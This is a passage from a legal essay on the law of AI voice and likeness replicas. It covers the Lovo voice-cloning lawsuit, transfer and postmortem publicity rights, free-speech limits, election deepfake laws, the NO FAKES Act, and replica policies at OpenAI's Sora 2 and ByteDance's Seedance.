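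According to the actors' complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, and Sage's buyer was one of its founders. Lovo cloned the two voices and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman, and they traced the voice to Lovo. Sage discovered that Lovo had played her real recording next to its clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices were unpopular, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available.

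The plaintiffs sued Lovo in May 2024. The federal judge's *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling decided which claims the law allows but did not determine what Lovo did.

The contract claim survived. Lovo argued that a promise with no end date needs a signed document that names the parties. Oetken held that the chat messages could be enough, and that a screen name can serve as a signature. Fiverr's standard terms let buyers use a voice recording "forever and for any purpose except for commercials". Without the messages, Lovo could have argued that those terms let it train its software on the recordings. Lehrman and Sage had a good answer because they had asked what the recordings were for, which many freelancers don't do.

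The trademark claims failed. Oetken accepted that the Lanham Act can protect a voice and that the claimant need not be a celebrity. But the act protects signs that identify the source of a product, and in his view the actors' voices were the product. He relied on a case about photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which showed what the calendar contained, not who had published it. He added that because the act doesn't require intent to copy, allowing the claim would also let Sage sue a newcomer to the trade whose natural voice resembled hers. A separate claim for false advertising failed partly because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones.

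Copyright protected the recordings but not the voices. Sage could sue over the clip that Lovo played to investors, but the actors could not sue over the clones' speech, because federal law allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one. The actors also claimed that Lovo had infringed their copyrights by training its software on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because the complaint didn't explain what training involves, but he allowed the actors to amend the complaint.

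The claim that dealt most directly with the cloning relied on the privacy statute that New York passed after Abigail Roberson lost her case. Lovo argued that because the legislature had recently added protection for digital replicas of dead people, it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a case brought by the actress Lindsay Lohan, that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, so legislators did not need to add replicas of the living. He reasoned that the statute protects a person's identity, and that Lovo could not escape it by giving the voices invented names.

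Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, since the statute sets a one-year limit that usually runs from first publication. Oetken thought the limit might restart each time a clone produces new speech, which an old photograph cannot do. If other courts agree, a company that keeps selling a clone could not defend itself by showing that it launched the clone years ago.

The consumer-protection claim survived because Lovo had promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they generated. If the actors had not consented, that promise was false and the subscribers risked being sued. New York lets a competitor sue when such deception draws customers away, so Lehrman and Sage could seek compensation for lost work.

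| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Nearest rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | Autonomy interest: the actors had set limits on the use |
| New York privacy statute | Survived | Autonomy interest |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Reputation, on the public's side; the actors' injury was market substitution |
| Copyright in the clip of Sage | Survived | Labor |
| Copyright, training | Dismissed, with permission to rewrite | Labor |
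| Copyright, the clones' speech | Dismissed | Labor, market substitution |
| Trademark (false association) | Dismissed | Reputation |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed: the privacy statute displaces it | Labor |
| Fraud | Dismissed: it repeated the contract claim, and the actors showed no recoverable loss | None in particular |

The labor rationale succeeded only for the clip, a particular performance Sage had recorded. This is close to the limit suggested by the soprano example. Market substitution counted only because Lovo had misled its subscribers. If the clones had been lawful, Lovo's promise would have been true and the actors would have had no claim for lost customers.

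### What happened next

The actors rewrote the training claim, and in September Lovo asked the court to reject it again in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The actors' October response, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), included a section on how the clones had affected the market for their recordings. Oetken never ruled on the rewritten claim. On May 27, 2026, three weeks before a hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) noted that the filing automatically halted the lawsuit, and Oetken put the case on hold. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors may recover little even if their claims are valid.

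If Lovo still has the recordings and voice models, its bankruptcy trustee may try to sell them. A buyer would get the files but not the actors' consent, because Lovo never had it. Anyone who used the clones for trade in New York would face the same privacy claim.

In a similar dispute, a California judge refused to throw out radio host David Greene's lawsuit over a voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Google has said that the voice came from an actor it hired, which makes the dispute more like the one over OpenAI's Sky voice than like *Lovo*. Book narrators have also sued Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI. Both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (August 2026).

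### When somebody else owns the recording

Lehrman and Sage could argue that they had sold only limited rights in their recordings, but many singers and narrators sold all of theirs. Two courts have reached opposite results on what the owner of a recording may do with the voice on it.

In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued over the use of her voice in Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J's hit "All I Have", which sampled her 1981 song "Very Special". Her record company, Elektra, owned the recording and had licensed the sample to Sony. Nobody had asked Laws or paid her. The Ninth Circuit held that federal copyright law overrode her claim, because she was really objecting to a licensed use of a copyrighted recording. The same court had earlier sided with Bette Midler over an imitation of her voice, so a singer can have a better claim against someone who imitates her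 than against someone who plays her actual voice.

In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist surnamed Yin in a case about an AI copy of her voice. Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The company gave them to a software firm, which used them to build a text-to-speech product, and Yin later found her voice in videos she had never recorded. The court applied the part of China's Civil Code on personality rights, which people have simply as persons and which protects a voice in much the same way as a likeness. It held that an AI voice is covered if listeners can connect it to the person through its timbre, intonation and style. Owning the recordings did not give the media company permission to make an AI version of Yin's voice. The court awarded her 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and ordered an apology, which fits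 a dignity-based justification better than a labor-based one.

The two decisions can be reconciled because Sony used words that Laws had sung, while the software firm made Yin's voice say new ones. A singer who agrees to a recording gives up some control over that performance but, like the actor in Kirkpatrick's example, does not consent to new performances.

A record company that trains a clone of a singer's voice on its own back catalog would test this distinction. It could cite *Laws* and argue that it is only using recordings it owns. But copyright in a recording does not let its owner stop imitations, so it does not seem to include the singer's permission to make one. The better view seems to be that the company can license the old songs without asking her but needs her agreement to make new ones with the clone.

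### Selling the whole right

In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), Rothman challenged the usual description of the right as freely transferable property. Her main worry is that someone other than the identity-holder could own the rights. A buyer could advertise products that the person despises, or stop her from using her own name and face. If the right is ordinary property, creditors can also take it without the person's consent. In 2006 the father of Ron Goldman, whom a civil jury had found O. J. Simpson liable for killing, asked a California court for Simpson's right of publicity as part payment of the judgment. The judge refused. Goldman's father had good reason to ask, but a ruling in his favor would also have helped a credit card company seeking the rights to a bankrupt actress's face.

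Oetken raised a similar concern in *Lovo* when explaining why trademark rights in identity need careful limits. The underwater explorer Jacques Cousteau transferred his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later used it to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. In another case, a judge ordered a social media influencer to hand over her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, but an appeals court later set aside part of the order.

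Defenders of transfer reply that the right is worth less to performers who depend on it for income if they cannot sell it. An actor who is ill or retiring may want all the money now, as a novelist might sell a copyright. A manager may not invest in an unknown singer who can take her replica elsewhere once she succeeds. On this view, forbidding the sale makes the performers it is meant to protect poorer, and it treats adults as unable to judge their own interests.

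A time limit on licenses can reduce what a performer is paid up front. Suppose a replica would earn $10,000 a year indefinitely, and buyers discount future income by 10 percent a year. The right to all of that income is worth $100,000 today, and a ten-year license is worth about $61,000. A performer limited to ten years gives up about $39,000 now, but she keeps the income from the eleventh year onward and can license it later. A buyer would pay only about $15,000 today for everything after the twentieth year. That is a poor price for a 19-year-old singer, who may want to make her own decisions at 39 and may be far more famous by then. On these assumptions, the argument for outright sale is stronger for an old performer than for a young one.

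People can also earn a great deal from a long license without selling their publicity rights. Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026) gives the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whose lifetime deal with Nike is worth about $1 billion, nearly twice what he has earned in salary. But a lifetime license has some of the dangers of a sale. The article also describes the release that contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign, which gives up their publicity rights forever and covers media not yet invented. Mundy-Jackson argues that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licenses for AI-generated performances unless legislators tell them otherwise. That seems right for the contestants, who get little in return and cannot know what they are permitting, but less obviously right for James, who has excellent lawyers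 and could ask for limits.

### Limits on replica contracts

Legislators in three states have regulated the clauses in these contracts without banning them. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, applies to contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if three conditions are all met:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
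- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that deals with replicas.

The rest of the contract remains valid. The law covers any new replica performance fixed since it took effect, so it can apply to clauses people signed years earlier. Illinois enacted a similar rule in August 2024, and New York's took effect at the start of 2025.

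Such a law would give the actors in *Lovo* another argument. Fiverr's phrase "for any purpose" doesn't describe a clone, and neither actor seems to have had a lawyer or a union contract for the job. If Lovo relied on that phrase to justify generating new speech instead of paying for sessions, a court could refuse to enforce it. It is less certain that the law would cover a contestant's release, because a producer could argue that the release isn't a contract for services.

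The laws require only that performers know what they are signing or have someone to advise them, which is a fairly modest protection of autonomy. A vague clause is enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it, and a specific clause is enforceable even if the performer had no help and the license lasts forever. The NO FAKES Act would be stricter, since it would cap licenses at ten years and ban transfers, while Tennessee's ELVIS Act allows outright sale.

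A deal announced in January 2026 shows how much a star may now license at once. Rich Sparkle Holdings, a small Hong Kong company listed in New York, agreed to buy the business of Khaby Lame, famous for silent comic videos on TikTok. Press reports valued the deal at about $975 million, payable in Rich Sparkle shares. The deal reportedly included exclusive commercial rights for 36 months and permission to use his face, voice and behavior to build an AI double that could sell products in many languages.

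The announcement does not prove that the shares changed hands or that anyone has built the double, though headlines often treated the sale as finished. The value of the payment also depends on the share price of a company that was little known before the deal. Lame agreed to a three-year term, after which he would regain control of commercial uses. He might still find it hard to undo what the double had said in the meantime, in languages he may not speak.

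### The dead and their heirs

*A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that under American law, claims based on dignity mostly end at death, consumer protection continues, and property rights fall somewhere in between. Relatives generally can't sue for defamation of the dead. Rhode Island makes an exception for defamatory obituaries, but only within three months of the death. The article defends such limits because the public has to be able to revise its opinion of dead presidents and pop stars.

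The market for dead celebrities has grown. They cost less than living ones and can't embarrass an advertiser with a new scandal. David Bowie's music catalog sold for $344 million, and his official Instagram account, which had grown to 1.9 million followers in the years after his death, helped persuade the buyer.

Property law has provided most of the control over replicas of the dead. California already gave heirs control over advertising and merchandise for 70 years, with broad exceptions for films and other creative works. AB 1836, which took effect in 2025, requires consent for a digital replica in those works too. Anyone who makes or distributes one without consent owes the rights holders at least $10,000. The law has exceptions for news, parody, criticism and documentaries, among other uses. It covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because they died,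 so a schoolteacher's widower could not use it to stop a film that used a digital replica of her.

New York's 2020 law on replicas of dead performers protects people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. It originally made a replica unlawful only if it was likely to deceive the public into thinking that somebody had authorized it, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to prevent such deception. In December 2025 the state dropped the deception requirement, and, as Rothman notes, the law now covers uses that deceive nobody. New York has in effect moved from a rationale based on reputation to one based on control. But because the performer is dead, that control belongs to whoever inherited or bought the right.

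In a 2024 article on postmortem privacy, Rothman and Anita Allen, another law professor, argue against the rule that privacy ends at death. Living people care about what will happen to them after they die, and relatives can be hurt by what others do to the dead. Both interests differ from an heir's interest in licensing fees, though an heir may care about all three.

Robin Williams restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death, so enforcing that restriction protects his own choice. Marilyn Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg, and when he died control passed to his widow, whom Monroe had hardly known. A license from the widow is hard to describe as Monroe's own choice. Many people would more readily accept that close relatives may object to a degrading fake, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate did before OpenAI stopped Sora users from generating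 him.

Treating the right as property also makes it taxable. In the dispute over Michael Jackson's estate, the Internal Revenue Service argued that his image and likeness had been worth $161 million when he died, and the Tax Court set the figure at about $4 million. Rothman has warned that heirs facing a large tax bill might have to sell or license a relative's identity even if they would rather not.

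The market substitution argument doesn't clearly favor heirs either. Replicas of dead actors compete with living actors, as the Darth Vader imitators found, but an estate that earns money from licensing a replica has no reason to protect living actors' jobs.

A fairer rule might let close relatives object to replicas for a limited time, since they may suffer from them and are the people most likely to know what the dead person wanted. New performances would be allowed only with the person's own written permission, given while alive. This rule would cost some estates a lot of money and prevent harmless tributes when nobody had thought to ask the person for permission. Heirs would still receive income from the films and recordings the person made.

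### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute over transfer is about how much money a ban would cost performers, which researchers could measure. If the NO FAKES Act passes, Tennessee singers will no longer be able to sell their federal right while alive. Researchers could compare the advances that record companies pay new artists there before and after the change, using states that never allowed such sales as a control. If advances hardly fall, performers have little to lose from a ban. If they fall sharply, the ban would cost new artists money when they most need it. The companies would have to share their contracts, and researchers would need to separate payments for replica rights from payments for the music.

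Researchers could also follow people who sold their rights and, after ten years, compare them with similarly famous people who granted short licenses. They would ask whether the buyer had used the replica in ways the seller opposed, whether the seller had been unable to take other work, and whether people in each group would sign again. Bankruptcy and divorce records would show how often people lose these rights without choosing to. Widespread regret among sellers would support Rothman's case even if they had been paid well.

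If nearly all sellers were happy with their bargains and the buyers had behaved well, a defender of the labor rationale would have no reason to forbid the sales. Someone who thinks that a person must always be able to refuse the next use would still object, because the sellers would have depended on the buyers' good behavior.

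## When free speech outweighs the claim

If a person can refuse each new use of her replica, she can block satirists and historians as well as advertisers. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including a court's power to order damages or the removal of a video. When a law singles out speech for its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work, and few laws pass this test.

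Post and Rothman point out that a 2015 Supreme Court decision, read literally, would subject the right of publicity to strict scrutiny, because liability depends on whether the speech identifies a particular person. That could invalidate most of the right. They doubt the Court meant to go that far, but they think judges must know which interest a claim protects before deciding whether it justifies restricting speech.

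### Three kinds of communication

Post and Rothman divide communication into public discourse, commercial speech and commodities. Public discourse is the speech through which people form public opinion, including films, books, news, art, comedy and celebrity gossip, and it gets the strongest protection. Commercial speech is mostly advertising for ordinary goods and services. Courts protect it because it informs buyers, so a legislature may ban advertisements that mislead them. Courts often treat commodities, such as mugs and pencil sharpeners, as having no free-speech value even when a famous face is printed on them.

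It is hard to say when free speech outweighs a person's claim to their likeness. In 1981 a New York court saw no constitutional problem with the model Christie Brinkley's claim over posters of her sold without permission. In 2006 another New York court protected a photographer who had taken a stranger's picture on the street and offered prints for $20,000 to $30,000, although the stranger objected too. Post and Rothman conclude that no mechanical test can decide such cases, and that a judge has to ask whether people are likely to use the item in the kind of exchange the First Amendment protects.

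A feature film that includes a digital replica is public discourse, the fake dental advertisement is commercial speech, and a key ring that talks in a singer's voice is probably a commodity. A companion chatbot with a celebrity's voice is harder to classify.

### How the four interests fare

| Interest | Public discourse | Commercial speech | Commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Can win, with exceptions like copyright's fair use | Same | Same |
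| Commercial value: confusion | Can win only if the deception is serious or explicit | Can win | Can win |
| Commercial value: diminishment and unjust enrichment | Loses | Probably can win | Can win |
| Control | Loses | May win | Can win |
| Dignity | Usually loses unless the speaker deliberately misled people | Probably can win | Can win |

The performance interest fares best against free speech defenses because the Supreme Court, in *Zacchini*, compared it to copyright. Copyright can restrict even important news, and the Court once allowed a claim against a magazine that published parts of a former president's unpublished memoirs. But copyright has protections for speech, chiefly fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. Post and Rothman argue that the right of performance needs the same exceptions.

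Of the claims based on commercial value, only confusion outweighs free speech in public discourse. If a candidate's video falsely presents a singer as a supporter, stopping it helps voters as well as the singer. The claim that a replica diminishes the value of her likeness fails there because the public may talk about a celebrity as much as it likes, even if it tires of her. Unjust enrichment fails because a novelist does not have to pay to use facts that everybody knows. In an advertisement, both of these claims probably succeed.

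Post and Rothman think the right of control, which corresponds to the autonomy interest, is unconstitutional in public discourse. People can decide what to disclose about themselves but not what others do with that information afterward. Even in advertising, it is unclear whether the right could protect someone who appears briefly in a crowd scene.

Dignity claims against public discourse usually lose because the government may not ban speech just for being offensive. Courts sometimes avoid this rule by deciding that a matter is of purely private concern. The wrestler Hulk Hogan won his suit against the website Gawker over a sex tape on that basis, although he was famous and Gawker published news. Post and Rothman find such decisions hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's precedents. A pornographic replica is at least as private as the tape, so its victim has a good but not certain argument.

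### The transformative-use test

The California Supreme Court took a different approach in *Comedy III* (2001), a case about Gary Saderup, an artist who sold his realistic drawing of the Three Stooges as prints and on T-shirts. Borrowing from fair use, the court asked whether he had added enough creative expression to turn the work into "something more than a mere celebrity likeness or imitation", and ruled that he had not. Two years later it protected a comic book whose villains, the Autumn brothers, were based on the rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, because the artists had changed the musicians' names and appearance and put them in a new story.

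An obvious weakness of the test is that it penalizes realism. Most photographs would fail it, though photography is plainly an art. A digital replica is realistic by definition, so the result depends heavily on whether a judge considers the replica alone or the whole work around it.

Two federal appeals courts faced that choice in 2013. Electronic Arts had made a college football video game whose players closely matched real ones, including Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, and Sam Keller, who had played quarterback at Arizona State and Nebraska. The game left out their names but reproduced details such as their jersey numbers, heights and weights. Users could change a player's appearance. Neither man had been paid, because college sports rules at the time barred athletes from selling their likenesses.

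In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and *In re NCAA*, which included Keller's suit, divided panels ruled for the athletes. The majorities focused on how the company had used each man's identity, and found that it had put a realistic quarterback on a realistic football field, doing what the real one was known for. The dissenting judges considered the whole game, including its stadiums, sounds and endless new matches, and thought the company had added a great deal. They feared that the majorities' approach would endanger any film or novel that showed a real person accurately.

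A judge's hypothetical in the litigation suggests what worried the majority. If the company could use a quarterback's likeness this way, a film studio might digitally recreate Tom Cruise and put him in a new film without hiring him. The new plot, sets and dialogue would make the whole film highly creative, so a test that counted only added creativity would let the studio win.

Market substitution and labor explain what is wrong with that film much better than the transformative-use test does. Cruise acts for a living, and the studio would be taking a performance it would otherwise have had to buy, however much scenery surrounded him. The athletes' case was weaker on this ground. No game replaced Hart on the field at Rutgers, and his loss was a licensing fee. That is closer to unjust enrichment, which Post and Rothman would reject as a justification in public discourse. They suspect that some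 judges treated video games more like merchandise than like films, although the Supreme Court had already given games full First Amendment protection in 2011.

The choice of claim mattered in another dispute with Electronic Arts. The retired football star Jim Brown sued over his appearance in a professional football video game. He lost his false-endorsement claim because courts restrict expressive works on that ground only when the use is explicitly misleading. Other retired players defeated the company's free-speech defense to a publicity claim over the same game. Brown then brought a publicity claim in state court, and the company agreed to a $600,000 judgment.

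In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), a California appeals court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's publicity and false-light claims over a realistic portrayal of her in *Feud*, a television drama about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. De Havilland, who was 100 when she sued, had not given permission for the portrayal, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. She also objected to invented scenes, including one in which her character used a crude word about her sister. The court held that no one, however famous, owns history or may veto a dramatist's account of it.

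FX hired an actress to play de Havilland, and she gave a new performance of her own. That matters more than how accurate the portrayal was. If accuracy alone counted against a work, de Havilland should have had a good case. Had FX instead built a replica from her films and used it in the same scenes, she could have said that FX had used her acting to make the drama. The story would deserve just as much protection, but FX would need a better reason for not asking her permission.

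### Election deepfakes

Recent rulings on election deepfake laws show that judges have little patience with restrictions on political replicas. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labeled it a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

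California's AB 2839 covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire was lawful only with a disclaimer, and the required type size could have made the disclaimer fill the screen.

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's law on election deepfakes in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in stopping them. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, and that it required no actual harm. He thought California could have relied on defamation and privacy law, limited suits to candidates harmed by false speech, or encouraged fact-checking.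 He wrote that the compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal, which helped persuade him that the law was too vague.

Mendez had already ruled against the companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove reported election deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). By March 2026 both sides had filed briefs on that law in the Ninth Circuit. The appeal may resolve little about replicas themselves, partly because it involves a separate question about platform immunity under Section 230.

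In January 2026, federal judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

A general replica statute such as Tennessee's or Illinois's avoids some of these defects. It does not single out elections, it covers flattering replicas as well as hostile ones, and it does not let strangers sue. But it may be harder to defend on the question of harm. Mendez stressed that the traditional exceptions to free speech usually require concrete injury or material gain to the speaker. A claim based on autonomy requires neither, because the person's only complaint is the lack of consent.

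### The argument over the NO FAKES Act

The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes a similar point about the federal bill. In *NO FAKES Act* (2025), a short brief on the version then before Congress, it accepts that deceptive replicas do real damage but argues that many uses in news, commentary and art are protected speech and that existing law already deals with much of the harm.

The bill has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, among other uses. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects that the list is closed, so protected speech that fits none of the categories would be unlawful. He also objects that satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, conditions the First Amendment does not set. When the judiciary committee discussed the bill, Senator Peter Welch said it was needed because of an AI advertisement attacking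 a Vermont congresswoman, which he said "was not satire". But the First Amendment protects an attack on an elected politician whether or not it is satire.

The takedown rules may matter more than the exceptions. At the bill's top rate of damages, a platform that wrongly leaves up about 1,300 replicas could owe about $1 billion, while one that wrongly removes a joke risks much less. EFF and nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, warned the committee in June 2026 that this would give objectors a "heckler's veto".

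The sponsors reply that the bill targets abuse and already protects speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office emphasizes scammers and online predators in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), and Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office describes the bill as "preserving free speech" in *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Supporters also point to a newer provision that lets a user contest a removal. Bigman gives them some support in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, which compares the 2025 bill with state laws. He thinks exceptions of this kind are probably enough to save the laws as written, though courts would still have to decide individual cases.

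That is a fair answer to the claim that the whole bill is unconstitutional, but a weaker one on takedowns, because most disputes would never reach a court. The user must sign the objection before a notary, and the platform may restore the video but does not have to. If it does, the person who complained can sue, and the video comes down again until a judge rules. A joke about an election could be out of date by then. Even some senators who let the bill through committee had doubts, including Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

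Law professor Lisa Ramsey, who criticized an earlier draft, made the most useful proposal. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Ramsey (2024) argued that a single claim covering every kind of harm was too broad to be constitutional. She recommended a separate claim for deceptive impersonation, and suggested that Congress could add others to protect performers' livelihoods and to stop sexually explicit fakes. Each claim would have its own defenses. For example, someone accused of deceptive impersonation could not plead satire if a reasonable viewer would take the replica for the real person. Her three claims fit the reputation rationale, market substitution and the narrow dignity interest, but they do not include a general right to refuse harmless replicas.

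### A satirical replica of a senator

Suppose a senator sues a comedian for posting a video in which a replica of her reads a banking bill aloud while a lobbyist turns the pages. A caption, visible throughout, says the video is AI-generated satire and that the senator took no part.

The senator's labor claim against the parody video fails. The software may have been trained on speeches that took her real work to prepare, but any right in those performances would come with something like fair use, which has long protected parody. She also can't argue that the video replaced her in the market, since nobody was going to hire her for the part. It may have taken a job from a human impressionist, but the impressionist has no right to the senator's face.

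The reputation claim fails against the comedian as long as reasonable viewers can see and understand the caption. It could succeed against someone who cropped out the caption and passed the clip off as leaked footage, knowing it was fake.

Her narrow dignity claim is also weak. The Supreme Court protected a magazine parody that described the minister Jerry Falwell having sex with his mother, and a replica reading a bill for a lobbyist is mild by comparison. If the replica were pornographic, her claim would be much stronger, and the caption would hardly affect it.

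That leaves the autonomy interest, which the caption doesn't answer because the senator still never agreed to appear. Her complaint has some moral weight, but it is a poor reason to let her stop the video. A senator with a veto could license a replica that praises her record, much as Mayor Adams used a clone of his own voice, and forbid every replica that mocks her. The law would be neutral on its face, yet voters would see only the replicas that politicians liked. Her lawyer could reply that the comedian could still draw her or hire an impressionist, as Kirkpatrick's theory would allow. But satirists normally choose their own medium, and this joke works partly because the imitation is convincing.

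A video of a schoolteacher with the same caption is a harder case. Letting her veto it would do little harm to public debate, because hardly anyone needs her replica to discuss public affairs. Under Post and Rothman's framework, her claim to control would still fail if a court classed the video as public discourse, but she could argue that it concerned a purely private matter.

If a court decided that the senator's video fell within a statute's satire exception, the constitutional question would remain open. An appeals court could settle it only by ruling on a labeled replica that fits no exception, misleads nobody, copies no particular performance and is not sexual. If the court applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the speaker, legislators would have to tie liability to a specific harm, as Ramsey proposed. If it treated control of a replica as a kind of copyright, the autonomy interest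 could justify letting people veto replicas of themselves even in films and comedy, and the outcome of most cases would depend on how broadly judges read the exceptions.

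## What each rationale asks of AI developers

An AI developer has to decide in seconds whether its software will make a replica, while a judge may rule on one years after its publication. Developers' published policies draw on all four rationales, usually without naming them. OpenAI faced most of the possible disputes over Sora 2 in about six months.

### Sora 2: opt-in for the living, opt-out for the dead

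OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025, with an app in which users could put themselves and their friends into short videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes how living people would consent. Users who wanted to appear recorded their face and voice as a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". They chose who could use it, could set conditions, such as that it must always wear a fedora, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete every video that included them, even other people's unfinished drafts.

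According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, the software would block depictions of all other real people and would not generate public figures from text prompts. OpenAI also barred video uploads and restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people.

The blocks did not always work. Users generated the actor Bryan Cranston, although he had never opted in, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that OpenAI apologized and promised to work with the union and the main talent agencies on stronger safeguards. In a joint statement of October 20, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), the parties acknowledged that Sora had generated Cranston "without consent or compensation". OpenAI's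 remedy dealt with consent, and neither of its launch documents mentions paying anyone for a likeness.

Dead people had much less protection. Users generated videos of Michael Jackson, Fred Rogers and Robin Williams, and they made Martin Luther King Jr. steal from a grocery store and speed away from police, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. King's daughter Bernice complained of "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image, Fortune (2025) reported. On October 16 OpenAI paused videos of King at the estate's request. The company cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Representatives of other estates could ask OpenAI to exclude a person from its videos.

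Under these rules, a living person could appear only after opting in, and a dead person could appear until somebody objected. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, criticizes this approach because it leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse. But if all the dead were covered by an opt-in rule, a history student couldn't show Napoleon, because nobody could give permission. A better rule might require permission, among the dead, only for people who died recently.

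The King dispute also shows the limits of labels. At launch every Sora video carried a visible watermark, so many viewers could tell that the footage of King was fake. The estate objected because the videos degraded him, and a watermark does not protect that narrow dignity interest.

Consent to a digital replica may not cover every use of it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, OpenAI's replica of her likeness, and a stranger made a video in which she was pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large pregnant bellies, which she recognized as fetish content. The software developer Simon Willison, who described the episode on his blog, doubted that any filter could anticipate the enormous range of fetishes. OpenAI later offered an optional setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

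In November 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, Fortune reported. OpenAI kept it and, on March 23, 2026, relaxed one of the original restrictions. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) let users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that those people had agreed. The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the app went offline on April 26. Downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and a deal to license Disney characters also ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributed the closure to an effort to simplify OpenAI's products. Sora's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether people will accept opt-in likenesses.

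### Seedance 2.0 and the trade in voices

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, began with fewer restrictions. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which its maker said took a two-line prompt, drew cease-and-desist letters from six Hollywood studios and a rebuke from SAG-AFTRA, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). When ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut in March 2026, it blocked users from making videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. It also added an invisible watermark to trace copies that people had altered or posted elsewhere, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026).

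Blocking face uploads protects private people most. A model can't copy a bus driver's face until a user supplies a photograph, but it may already have learned Tom Cruise's face from its training data. To protect Cruise, a developer also has to check prompts and finished videos. By July, CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) listed prompt blocking among the company's measures against unauthorized likenesses.

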